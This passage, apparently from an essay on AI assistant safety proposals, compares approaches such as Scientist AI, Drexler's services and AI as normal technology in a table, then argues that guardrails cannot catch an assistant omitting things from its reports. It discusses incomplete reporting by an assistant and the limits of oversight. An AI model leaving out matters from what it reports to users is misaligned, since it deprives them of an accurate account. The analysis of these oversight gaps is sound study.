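| Scientist AI | Not as a Scientist AI, but possibly as an agent under its guardrail | Either, though the guardrail may block the resulting actions |
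| Drexler's services | For a bounded errand, but not for an open-ended brief to be helpful | The user |
| Cyborgism | No, because it delegates | The user |
| AI as normal technology | Yes, with limited access, monitoring and reversible actions | Either, as long as people can oversee the results |

Most of these safeguards would apply after the assistant has picked a task. A guardrail can block a harmful purchase, but it has nothing to block when the assistant overlooks an insurance policy. A ban on unapproved action would not prevent that omission either.

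Aguirre comes closest to addressing this problem in a separate proposal that AI assistants have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the user's interests ahead of the provider's. This would forbid a company from favouring errands that earn it a commission. But even a loyal assistant has to guess what its user cares about, and if asked what it left out, it would have to guess again about what to list. A user who occasionally goes through a month of bills and messages without the assistant can compare them with what it reported and find omissions, such as a lapsed insurance policy.
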